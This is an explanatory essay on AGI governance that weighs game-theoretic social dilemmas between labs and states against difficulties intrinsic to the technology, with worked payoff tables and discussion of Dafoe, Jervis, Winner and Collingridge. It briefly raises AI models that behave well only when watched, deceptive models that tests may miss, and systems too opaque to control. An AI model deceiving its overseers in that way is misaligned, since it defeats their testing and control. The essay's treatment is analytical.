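# Whether Social Dilemmas or the Technology Itself Make AGI Hard to Govern

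## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that could do most of the thinking people now do at work and in the armed forces. Technology companies in the United States and elsewhere are trying to build it. Governing AGI means getting these companies to build and use it in ways that turn out well for everyone else too. People who study this give different reasons why it is hard.

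The managers of a hypothetical laboratory want six more months to test a new model, but they release it now because a rival is about to release a similar one and would take their customers. They would wait if the rival waited. A second laboratory has no rival close behind. Its model has passed every test its engineers can think of, but they do not know whether those tests would catch a model that behaves well only when watched. If every developer in the world signed and kept an agreement to slow down, the first laboratory would have its six months. The second would also have more time, which might help, but its engineers would still lack a test they could trust.

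Writers on AI policy describe both predicaments. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, cite the worry that even developers who want to be careful may feel compelled to rush, for fear that competitors will overtake them. Dafoe, in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, treats the engineers' trouble as a principal–agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent that knows more than the principal does. An advanced AI agent might also be far more intelligent than the people in charge, who may then not know which questions to ask or where to look.

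### Where the line runs

Abraham and colleagues distinguish risks that stem from advanced technology itself from risks that arise from incentives, and international coordination could address the second kind. They offer their game-theoretic model as a shared basis for policymakers to tell the two apart.

The distinction between social dilemmas and the technology itself is easier to state than to apply. The report lists uncontrolled AGI, misuse by people who want weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers among the dangers of hurried development, and the model combines them all into a single cost. But instability between great powers is surely a matter of rivalry.

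An obstacle can be "addressable by cooperation" and still be hard to overcome. Dafoe points out that governments agree nuclear war would be terrible, yet they still cannot cut the world's nuclear arsenal to a few hundred warheads. An obstacle belongs on the incentive side if an agreement that everyone kept would remove it, however unlikely that agreement is.

A government needs to know whether an obstacle comes from a social dilemma or from the technology itself, because the remedies differ. Treaties and inspections can let a developer take precautions without losing out to less careful competitors, but if developers don't know how to control their systems, these measures mostly provide more time to find out. Research on control can produce better tests, but a laboratory in a hurry may skip them. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, argues more generally that the right interventions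 depend on technical facts, on who is likely to build the systems and on what governance is feasible, and that much disagreement about strategy results from different views on these questions.

### What the words mean, and who disputes them

Abraham and colleagues define AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. This is probably the most useful definition for questions about rivalry, because what a government hopes or fears from AGI depends on the work it can do and hardly at all on whether it resembles a human mind. Later in the same report, they add that AGI is a discontinuous change from existing AI, with materially different payoffs. AI that gradually took over one kind of work after another, over many years, would meet the first definition but not the second. Describing AGI development as a race with a finish line assumes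 something like the discontinuity in the second definition.

Other definitions compare AI with a person instead of with a list of jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, researchers give AI systems the kinds of tests psychologists give people, following the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, and convert the results into a score on which 100 per cent means AGI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level" as a basis for any theoretical definition. The comparison has no fixed reference point, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks should count or how to combine the results. Specifying a well-educated adult narrows the comparison but only partly answers this objection.

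Researchers also disagree about what tests measure, a dispute that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) surveys. François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that a developer can raise a system's skill with enough training data without giving it any general ability to reason. In 2023, Morris and colleagues distinguished depth (how well a system performs a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can perform), and judged the systems of that time competent at only a narrow range of tasks.

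More evidence may not end the argument. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likens AGI to what the philosopher Gallie called essentially contested concepts. These are terms, often from politics or art, that judge as well as describe, so competent users keep disagreeing even when they have all the facts. When researchers claimed in 2023 that an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI, their critics largely agreed with them about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted.

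A similar dispute, this time partly about the facts, followed OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge whether Astra qualified, as Axios reported in *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that this definition contains a value judgement about which work is valuable. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told the same outlet he was very confident that there are trivial tasks an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

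Money has also depended on the definition of AGI. Simon Willison has traced on his weblog a clause in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft under which Microsoft kept certain exclusive rights until AGI arrived. A later version required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Rival states have no such panel. If they cannot agree on when somebody has reached AGI, they will also find it hard to agree on who has won the race to build it, or on whether a party to a treaty has broken its limits.

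Superintelligence goes beyond AGI to mean AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, including scientific creativity and social skills as well as economically useful work. The US government has recently made the term less clear. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in executive branch documents. A few days earlier, Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) had described the plan as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing technical term. For now the new term means the same as "artificial intelligence" does in federal statute, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so a federal document may call quite modest software superintelligence. The president's science adviser has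 until late November 2026 to propose a legal definition.

A transformative technology is one whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Dafoe quotes two definitions of transformative AI. Karnofsky's, from 2016, requires a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution, while Dafoe's own, from 2018, requires radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Neither requires AI to think like a human. The steam engine transformed society without having any intelligence. Many narrow AI systems could together do the same without any of them being AGI, and an AGI that nobody used would have little effect on society.

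Governance includes more than law. Dafoe defines it as shaping behaviour through institutions to achieve social goals, and he counts norms and rituals as institutions along with regulators and legislatures. He gives "AI governance" a descriptive sense, which covers whatever policies, norms and laws shape how people build and deploy AI, and a normative sense, which is the aspiration that these lead to good decisions. The claim that AGI is hard to govern concerns the normative sense, because norms and rules will exist in any case and the worry is that they will not be good enough.

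The accord that Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on the day of the renaming order is an example of governance without law. Hindustan Times, in *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, reports that the accord calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It specifies no penalties. Such an accord may get rivals to check their models when each alone would have been tempted to skip the work, but it cannot ensure that the auditors' checks would detect a dangerous model, however many companies sign.

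### How to read a game

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, who may be people, firms or states, and each player has a set of possible actions. For every combination of actions, each player has a payoff, a number that represents how much the player values the result, counting everything it cares about, such as money, safety or pride. When the result depends on chance, the payoff is an average weighted by probability, so an equal chance of 10 or 0 counts as 5.

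Suppose two bakers on the same street, Anna and Ben, each decide whether to open on Sundays. If both close, they get a day off and lose few sales, because most of their Sunday customers buy bread on Saturday instead. If only one opens, that baker takes customers from the other. If both open, they share a little extra trade but lose their day off.

| | Ben closes | Ben opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anna closes | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
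| Anna opens | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Anna chooses the row and Ben the column, and each cell lists Anna's payoff first. Anna's best response is the action that gives her the highest payoff given what Ben does, so we find it by comparing her payoffs within a column. If Ben closes, she gets 3 by closing and 4 by opening. If Ben opens, she gets 1 by closing and 2 by opening. Opening is her best response either way, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other player does. Ben's payoffs mirror hers, so opening is dominant for him too.

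Both therefore open, and each gets 2. This combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If Anna closed while Ben stayed open, she would drop from 2 to 1. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for the players. Both bakers would prefer the 3 they each get when both close, but that is not an equilibrium because either could get 4 by opening. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

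Suppose the bakers sign a pact under which anyone who opens on a Sunday pays the other 2. If Anna opens alone, she keeps 4 − 2 = 2, and Ben has 1 + 2 = 3. If both open, the payments cancel and each has 2 as before. Closing now gives Anna 3 whatever Ben does, while opening gives her 2, so closing has become the dominant strategy and the pact has removed the obstacle. The pact works because each baker can see whether the other is open and can collect the money. It would not help them with a new oven that neither knows how to check for gas leaks.

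An equilibrium can also exist where no player has a dominant strategy. Suppose the fine goes to charity instead, and the pact lapses if both bakers open. A baker who opens alone now gets 2, and the one who stays closed gets 1. Each still gets 3 if both close and 2 if both open. Anna does best by copying Ben, because if he closes, she gets 3 by closing and 2 by opening, and if he opens, she gets 2 by opening and 1 by closing. The game has two equilibria, one where both close and one where both open, and which one the bakers end up in depends on what each expects the other to do.

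With AGI, the players are usually laboratories or states, and the payoffs are guesses. Trump gave his guess at the signing of the accord: "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." He added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A player who believes this puts the payoff for coming second near zero. That belief alone is enough to make the player race harder, whatever AGI turns out to be worth. Abraham and colleagues instead assume that the country that comes second still gains something by adopting what the other has built.

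Predictions of this kind usually assume that the players understand the game they are in. Dafoe doubts that leaders in a technology race would, since they may be facing it for the first time. He repeats an economists' joke that a quick way to raise 100 dollars is to auction off 10 dollars and make every bidder, including the losers, pay what they bid. Some bidders will fail to see that nearly all of them would do better to stay out, and keep raising their bids.

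### Three possible answers

Rivalry may account for most of the difficulty. Dafoe counts security competition between great powers among the hardest dynamics to govern, because no authority above them can enforce a bargain. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration until rivals can coordinate on the basis of shared knowledge of the risks. If rivalry is the main problem, a world with one careful developer would have much less to worry about.

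The difficulty may instead come mainly from the technology. Dafoe also provides material for this view. He classes AI among "intelligence technologies", along with bureaucracies, markets and the general staffs of armies. People rely on these to solve problems but cannot always control them. Companies commit fraud, for example, and armies stage coups. If societies have only patchwork methods for controlling organisations made up of people, even a sole developer with the best intentions might well fail to control something more intelligent than itself.

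Or the question may not divide in this way. Dafoe expects the technical problem of controlling AI and the political problem of controlling powerful organisations to "intertwine and compound" as AI strengthens some of those organisations. This gives the idea some support, but political control is not the same as rivalry, and two causes can interact and still need separate remedies. The connection is tighter in the model that Abraham and colleagues built, where whether two countries face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the danger of hurried development compares with the advantage of being first. That danger is partly a fact about the technology, and the countries act on their estimate of it. If the kind of game they are playing depends on that estimate, nobody can work out how much of the difficulty is due to rivalry without first asking how dangerous the technology is.

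## What a social dilemma is and what only looks like one

Anna and Ben, the bakers who both open on Sundays, are in a social dilemma. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave one of the first formal definitions of the term in *Social Dilemmas* (1980). Each person gets a higher payoff by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, yet everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. Defecting here means making the choice that is worse for the group, whether or not anyone promised to cooperate.

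Dawes gives the example of Eugene, Oregon, where residents are asked to leave their cars at home during pollution alerts. A single car makes no noticeable difference to the air, so each resident does better by driving, and anyone who cycles breathes the drivers' exhaust. But if they all drive, they are worse off than if they had all cycled.

Dawes's definition compares each person's payoffs only with that same person's other payoffs. A different definition might call a situation a dilemma whenever people harm others more than they benefit themselves. This is easy to check for herdsmen who share a pasture, because their gains and losses are both measured in pounds of beef. If ten bulls on the pasture weigh 1,000 pounds each, and an eleventh would bring them all down to 900, a herdsman who adds it to the one he already has goes from 1,000 pounds to 1,800. He gains 800 pounds, while the other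 herdsmen lose 900 in total. But we have no common unit for comparing a driver's convenience with the damage to a cyclist's lungs, or an AI company's profits with a small chance of disaster for people who own no shares in it.

Dawes uses "payoff" to mean an external reward such as money or security. People also care about their friends and their consciences, so they may cooperate even when the external rewards favour defecting. He remarks that few of us would take $500 and leave a friend with nothing if we could have $498 each. Under his definition, managers who test a model thoroughly at a loss to their company have faced a dilemma and cooperated. If payoffs instead include everything a player cares about, as they did for the bakers, those managers may never have been in a dilemma.

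### Greed and fear

Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can chase a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing. Each would rather hunt the stag if the other will, so defecting to chase a hare is not a dominant strategy, and by Dawes's definition the stag hunt is not a social dilemma. *The psychology of social dilemmas* (Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues, 2013) counts it as one, because its definition requires only that defecting is sometimes tempting and that everyone ends up worse off if all defect than if all cooperate.

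The broader definition is more useful for AI governance. Two laboratories that would each slow down if they trusted the other to do the same can get just as stuck as Anna and Ben, and an agreement could help them too.

Labeling the payoffs with four letters makes such games easier to compare. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff.

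| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R | S |
| You defect | T | P |

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes two reasons to defect. Greed is the wish to exploit a cooperator, measured by T − R, and fear is the wish to avoid being exploited, measured by P − S. A player in a prisoner's dilemma has both, while a player in a stag hunt has only fear. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) builds on the same idea in its definition of a social dilemma, which requires that R exceed both P and S and that greed, fear or both be present.

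It adds that 2R must exceed T + S, so that the pair cannot get a higher total from one exploiting the other than from both cooperating. If T were 8, R 3 and S 1, two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 4.5 each, more than the 3 each would get from steady cooperation. This condition adds up different people's payoffs, which Dawes was careful to avoid. If the players meet repeatedly, though, we can read it as comparing two long-run averages for the same person.

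### Five games and their remedies

The orderings below follow *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025). The numbers and examples are only illustrations.

Two companies each decide whether to spend a month testing a chatbot before they release it. They are in a **prisoner's dilemma** if each company does best when it skips testing and the other tests (T), second best when both test (R), third best when neither tests (P), and worst when it tests and the other doesn't (S). In symbols, T > R > P > S.

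| | B tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A skips tests | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Trust alone does not help here, because a company that is certain its rival will test does best by skipping its own tests. The companies need enforcement, such as the fine in the bakers' first pact. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even a company that wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to keep up its safety standards without outside enforcement.

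Enforcement also costs something. Each company gains only 1 when both test instead of both skipping, so an inspectorate that cost each of them more than 1 would leave them worse off than if both had skipped. Dawes warns that this can happen in practice. Each company would also prefer the other to pay the inspectors, which creates what Van Lange and colleagues call a second-order dilemma.

In a **stag hunt**, R > T > P > S. For example, two laboratories each decide whether to tell the other about failures they find in their own models.

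| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A stays silent | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

These laboratories need assurance, meaning good reason to believe the other will cooperate. How sure each must be depends on the payoffs. If A thinks B will report with probability p, reporting is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A, and silence is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Reporting is better when p is above one half. But if a laboratory that reported alone would get −5 instead of 1, perhaps because newspapers would ruin it, A would have to be more than seven-eighths sure that B will report. Two laboratories may therefore both stay silent even if neither wants to exploit the other.

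In **chicken**, T > R > S > P. For example, two companies rely on the same free software, and each wants the other to pay to fix a security flaw in it.

| | B pays | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A refuses | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This game has greed but no fear, since a company that expects the other to refuse does best by paying. The problem is solved if the companies can agree on who pays, for instance by taking turns. Sharing the cost every time would also require enforcement, because each company would still gain by letting the other pay it all.

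In **harmony**, R > S > T > P. For example, two companies decide whether to protect their models from thieves, and each would lose more in a theft than the protection costs.

| | B guards | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A guards | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
| A does not | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is the dominant strategy, so there is no dilemma to resolve. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) also uses the name for games in which T is greater than S, provided that R is the highest payoff and P the lowest.

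In **deadlock**, T > P > R > S. Two armies would each rather that both had AI-guided drones than that neither did.

| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Neither army would sign a treaty to abstain, because both would lose by it. *‘Cooperation under Anarchy’ by Oye, 1985* quotes the political scientist Kenneth Oye, who explained deadlock by an "absence of mutual interest". The two armies have nothing to resolve between them, though the people living under the drones may still see a problem.

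Both players defecting is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock, so we cannot tell which of these games two companies are playing just by seeing them race. We would also have to know what each would do if it were sure the other would stop, and whether each would prefer both stopping to both racing.

### More than two players

With many players, the usual example of a social dilemma is providing a public good, which nobody can stop others from using and which one person's use does not use up. Published research on how to test AI models is a fair example. Suppose each of ten laboratories can spend 1 on research that is worth 0.3 to every laboratory, including itself. This meets both of Dawes's conditions, because a laboratory that pays loses 0.7 whatever the others do, but if all ten pay, each gets back 3 and is ahead by 2.

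Some things that are useful for safety are not public goods. A company can sell a testing service and refuse it to anyone who doesn't pay, so it has a commercial reason to provide one. De Neufville (2021) notes in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a review he wrote with Seth Baum, that private and group interests are typically easy to align over goods like this, which sellers can withhold but use does not exhaust. He also distinguishes races, where individual and group interests can diverge, from problems such as agreeing on common AI platforms, where they mostly coincide. Even a race is not necessarily harmful, since it might bring useful AI sooner.

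In their review, de Neufville and Baum also ask whether success depends mainly on one actor's effort or requires many to contribute. Economists call one extreme case a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful contributor determines the result. Suppose several laboratories hold the same dangerous software, and thieves need to steal only one copy. Each laboratory can spend 1 on security, and each gains 2 if all of them do, but nothing otherwise. This is a stag hunt with many hunters. Spending is worthwhile for a laboratory only if the chance that all the others will spend is above one half. If each of the others is 95 per cent likely to spend, independently of the rest, that chance is about 63 per cent with nine others and 36 per cent with twenty. A laboratory in the larger group may therefore have too little reason to spend, even though all the others are quite trustworthy.

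In a best-shot problem, the outcome depends only on the greatest single effort. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect a deceptive model and publishes it, the others need not find it again. They may all wait for somebody else to pay for the research, much as in a game of chicken. But one laboratory may want the answer badly enough to pay for it alone, which would solve the problem.

Some problems fall between these extremes and require a minimum number of players to cooperate, but not all. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models AI researchers who decide whether to follow an ethical code. Each researcher who follows it gives up a fraction of what they have. If too few in a group follow it, everyone in the group risks a further loss.

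Suppose a group of five needs three followers, following costs a tenth of one's holdings, and failure brings an 80 per cent chance of losing everything. A researcher who expects exactly two others to follow keeps 0.9 of their holdings by following and only 0.2 on average by refusing. One who expects fewer followers keeps an average of 0.1 by following and 0.2 by refusing, and one who expects more keeps 0.9 by following and 1 by refusing. Following is therefore the better choice only for someone whose choice decides whether the group succeeds. LaCroix and Mohseni introduce their subject as a situation in which nobody has an individual incentive to cooperate, but in their own model a researcher in that position does have one.

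LaCroix and Mohseni simulated a population of 100 researchers who tended to copy those doing better than themselves. With some settings, the only stable result was that everybody ignored the code. With others, a mix of researchers who followed the code and researchers who ignored it was also stable. They recommend seeking agreement in small groups, on commitments that require little sacrifice, where people think the risk of failure is high. The advice about small groups makes sense because one person is more likely to decide the outcome in a group of five than in a group of twenty. It may be harder to apply to an international agreement, which has to include everyone who can build the dangerous system.

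### The security dilemma

States often fear each other because the steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make others less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis examined this problem, known as the security dilemma, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). For example, a program that finds flaws in software lets a government fix the control systems of its own power grid, but it would also help that government break into a neighbour's. The neighbour cannot be sure which use the government intends, so it builds a similar program, and the first government then has more to fear as well.

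Neither government in this story wants to attack. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Jervis's central argument is that states with fundamentally compatible goals can still end up in competition and even at war. In deadlock, by contrast, each side would reject mutual restraint even if it were certain of the other's good intentions.

Jervis used the prisoner's dilemma to work out when states are more likely to cooperate. In the notation above, it helps if S is not too far below P, T is not much above R, R is high, and P is low. It also helps if each state expects the other to cooperate. He added that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. These last two conditions depend largely on the weapons themselves, so how much two peaceful governments frighten each other depends on the technology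 they are building as well as on trust.

Wagner argues in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. The objection has some force against the tables above, because their players choose once and without communicating, while governments can talk, watch each other and change their minds. The tables can show what kind of obstacle two governments face, but they are poor at predicting what those governments will do next.

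### Four failures that are not social dilemmas

People can also reach bad results when nobody faces a social dilemma. Even then, the cause may be what people want or believe rather than the technology. Four such failures come up often in arguments about AI.

A company may be mistaken about its own interest. Suppose its managers skip a month of testing to get ahead of a rival, and then a fault that the tests would have found costs more in refunds and lawsuits than the early release earned. If testing would have been more profitable whatever the rival did, the managers were in a harmony game but thought they were in a prisoner's dilemma. They needed better information about the cost of faults, and could have acted on it without any agreement with the rival.

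The same mistake is possible with AGI, on a larger scale. A blog post, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), describes the AGI race as a permanent prisoner's dilemma and ranks its outcomes from 1 to 4, with the 4 going to whoever races alone. It concedes that this prize need not be real, as long as the people deciding whether to race believe in it. A developer that races may lose control of what it builds, which would put its payoff nearer to 1. If only T falls from 4 to 1, racing is no longer the better choice against a cooperator, but it is still the better choice against a racer. Correcting the mistake would therefore remove greed as a reason to race but not fear, and each side would also have to know that the other had learned the same thing.

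Two actors may also want incompatible things. The US government called its July 2025 plan "Winning the AI Race", and Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* criticises the idea of such a race for framing innovation as zero-sum, meaning that one side can gain only what the other loses. If two governments care only about coming first, and each has an even chance of doing so whether both race or both slow down, then R equals P. Slowing down together gains them nothing, so they are in conflict but not in a social dilemma.

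Such a motive can turn a social dilemma into a plain conflict. In the stag hunt above, a laboratory that stays silent while the other reports gets 3 to the other's 1. If the laboratories cared only about the difference between their payoffs, that outcome would be worth 2 to the silent one and −2 to the other, while reporting together and staying silent together would both be worth 0. Each laboratory would then do better by staying silent whatever the other did, and the two would gain nothing by cooperating. But few governments can be wholly indifferent to how they themselves fare in a race. Chatham House describes the promise of AGI as an advantage that rivals could not match, and losing the race as an existential risk. A government that wants to win mainly because it fears losing might accept a draw if it could count on one.

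Harm to outsiders is easier to mistake for a social dilemma, because the public sees companies racing and itself in danger. In the table below, two firms each gain from racing, and the public bears the risk. The third number in each cell is the public's payoff.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 4, −5 |
| A races | 4, 1, −5 | 3, 3, −10 |

The firms are in deadlock, since each gets 3 when both race and only 2 when both hold back. They have no reason to agree on restraint, and if they trusted each other more, they might only lobby together against regulation. The public's losses are what economists call an externality, an uncompensated effect on others. Suppose a law made the firms pay for those losses and split the bill when both raced. A firm that raced alone would then get 4 − 5 = −1, and if both raced, each would get 3 − 5 = −2. Each firm would do better by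 holding back, whatever the other did. The law would work only if the firms could pay, and after a real catastrophe they probably could not.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* also includes humanity as a third party, but in its table both developers and humanity prefer mutual cooperation to mutual racing. That is a prisoner's dilemma with harm to outsiders added, so the developers would have reason to agree on restraint and would mainly need help keeping to it. Which table is more accurate depends on the danger. Losing control of AI would put the managers of the company that built it at risk along with everyone else, but if the company's hiring software rejects qualified applicants because of their race, the managers may never notice.

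Finally, people who act on behalf of others may have different aims from those they act for, which is called a principal–agent problem. For example, a legislature (the principal) might set up a government agency (its agent) to test AI models strictly, but the agency might go easy on the companies to keep its access to their models. The agency would have this conflict with the legislature even if only one company built AI.

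*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) applies the term "social dilemma" to a similar conflict. A developer discovers that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities, and her managers are indifferent to her complaint or threaten to replace her. Strümke and colleagues admit that her situation does not fit the usual examples of social dilemmas, and they liken it to a principal–agent problem. That seems the better description, because she and her employer would still want different things if she were the only developer in the world, although in this case the agent, the developer, is on the public's side.

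Developers do face a related social dilemma, however. The threat to replace her works only because another developer would take the job. If all developers refused unethical work, none would have to fear losing a job by refusing, but a developer who refuses alone does risk it. Strümke and colleagues propose a binding professional code like the one doctors have, which could work as an agreement among developers. They expect it to help companies too, since a company that could find no one to do unethical work could not be drawn into using such work to compete. But this is close to a weakest-link problem, because a company may need only a few willing developers, so the code could fail even if most of the profession kept it.

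## What makes a difficulty intrinsic to a technology

Greed, fear, mistakes and conflicting aims can all make AGI hard to govern, but many writers think it would be hard to govern even without them. They call some of its dangers inherent, intrinsic or part of its very nature, and these terms can mean several things.

A car that weighs a tonne and a half does great damage if it hits someone at speed in any country, so this danger is intrinsic to the car. Any car must also be able to carry people away quickly, so bank robbers can use any car to escape. Exhaust fumes come from the petrol engine, and electric cars have none, although for most of the twentieth century the fumes seemed just as intrinsic to cars.

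Claims about AGI differ in the same way. Some are true of the technology whatever the circumstances. For example, a neural network, the type of program behind today's leading AI systems, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the list can copy it, and this would be true even if everyone had good intentions. But a copy causes trouble only if someone wants to misuse it and has the computers to run it, so few difficulties of governance are intrinsic in this strict sense.

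Other claims hold for every way of building AGI, because they follow from the definition. For example, AI that can substitute for human thinking on most military tasks can help plan an attack. Dafoe calls technologies with both peaceful and dangerous uses dual-use, and he expects the two uses to be harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology.

Still other claims hold only for today's methods. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out that programmers adjust a neural network's weights over and over until it scores well, rather than telling it how to do its task. Nobody understands the resulting numbers well enough to predict reliably what the network will do. If researchers learned to read the weights, or found another way to build AGI, this difficulty could disappear as exhaust fumes did.

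Writers on AGI often shift between these meanings. Aguirre writes that the superhuman AI "currently being pursued" would be uncontrollable by its very nature. He asks, "how can we control something that we can neither understand nor predict?" The question concerns the opacity of current neural networks, while "nature" suggests something no method could change. His argument that such a system could far outstrip its supervisors in speed depends less on opacity. But he also allows that humanity might one day build more powerful and independent systems, once it understands how to do so safely, and he pictures these as wise benefactors more than as tools. So he seems to think that we might never be able to control such systems, but that they need not be dangerous once we know how to build them safely.

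Reassuring claims can also mistake a current limit of AI for a permanent one. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) told researchers that an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without human help. He said this was true "for the time being". Leaving out those words turns a remark about the agents of July 2026 into a law about AI. A better candidate for a law, from the same talk, is that no AI will predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they ruin the forecast. That limit comes from the atmosphere, so it holds for any method.

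### Technologies that require a political arrangement

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner asked whether a technology can bring a particular political order with it. He thought some designs merely serve the politics of the person who ordered them. His best-known example was a set of low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which the planner Robert Moses was said to have built to keep buses, and the poor and black New Yorkers who relied on them, from reaching the beach. Dafoe repeats the story, with the word "allegedly", in *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, an interview with Rob Wiblin. Cars could have passed under higher bridges just as well, so if the story is true, the exclusion came from Moses and not from any technical requirement of the bridges.

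Winner argued that other technologies are political in themselves, and he separated a strong version of this claim from a weak one. In the strong version, a technology requires a certain social arrangement. His clearest case was the atom bomb, which is so deadly that anyone who has one must keep it under a strict, centralised chain of command. In the weak version, a technology is strongly compatible with an arrangement but does not require it. Advocates of solar power, for example, said it suited democracy because households and towns could run their own panels, though a single company could also own all the panels in a country.

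Winner also noticed that a technology may impose a requirement only on the people who run it. A democracy can manage its nuclear weapons through a rigid hierarchy and try to stop that hierarchy from spreading to the rest of its government.

With AGI, the weak claim is easier to defend. Dafoe expects political control to become possible over much more of life as decisions move from people to algorithms that officials can inspect and change, which is likely to shift power from citizens to the state. This makes AI compatible with a strong central authority, but a legislature could still forbid officials to use it that way. The strong claim would be that AGI, like the atomic bomb, is too dangerous to leave outside a strict chain of command. If that were true, even a world without rivalry would have to decide whom to trust at the top of the chain.

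### Too early to know and too late to change

David Collingridge described another difficulty, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

American cities are an example of the later stage. Dafoe notes in the interview that once builders had spread them out to suit the car, it became hard to give them dense, walkable centres. The early stage is easy to underrate because new technologies tend to look harmless. His handbook chapter mentions the cumbersome printing press, the slow prototype railway and the massive computer that was hard to program.

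Even a good forecast may give governments little to act on. In the late 1920s some military analysts believed that unstoppable bombers would transform war by dropping poison gas on cities. Dafoe thinks they were wrong about the date and the weapon but right about the strategic logic of the nuclear age. A treaty based on their forecast would have covered aeroplanes and gas but not uranium.

The ignorance in this dilemma probably depends little on rivalry, since a developer without competitors cannot see the future either. Entrenchment is partly a conflict of interests. Suburban homeowners may fight a change that would lower the value of their homes, and a government could remove this obstacle by compensating them. But even if everyone wanted a compact city, they would still have to pay to build it.

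Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can still correct easily when they discover a mistake. This works only if someone can still make the correction, and people who fear losing control of AI doubt that anyone could.

### How competition selects technologies

Calling a difficulty intrinsic assumes that we can separate the technology from the rivalry around it. But rivals also influence which technologies people build.

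Scholars have argued for decades about how much choice people have over technology. Dafoe recalls that from the 1960s to the 1980s, writers such as Winner, Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul described technology almost as a force with a will of its own. A later generation studied particular inventions in detail and found no such force, only people with interests and competing ideas about what a bicycle or a plane should look like. By the time Dafoe was a doctoral student at Cornell, serious scholars regarded "technological determinism" as a mistake and would not admit to it.

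Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that both sides could be right, at different scales. Up close, we see inventors and users making choices. Over longer periods, military and economic competition favours societies that adopt powerful technologies, and those that refuse may fall under the control of others. He called this military–economic adaptationism. Japan, for example, had deliberately limited its technology for centuries before Commodore Perry arrived in 1853 with steam-powered American warships and forced it to open to trade. The compulsion came from Perry rather than from the steam engine itself, and within 15 years Japan had begun a desperate effort to catch up.

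Dafoe has since applied this idea to AI in his handbook chapter, where he argues that competition gives people a reason to sacrifice anything they value that gets in the way of winning. He calls this value erosion, and cutting corners on safety is one example. The US Department of Defense long preferred to keep a human involved in its weapons' decisions. But according to a 2018 report that Dafoe quotes, even officials who favoured this policy conceded that they could not keep to it where a weapon must respond instantly.

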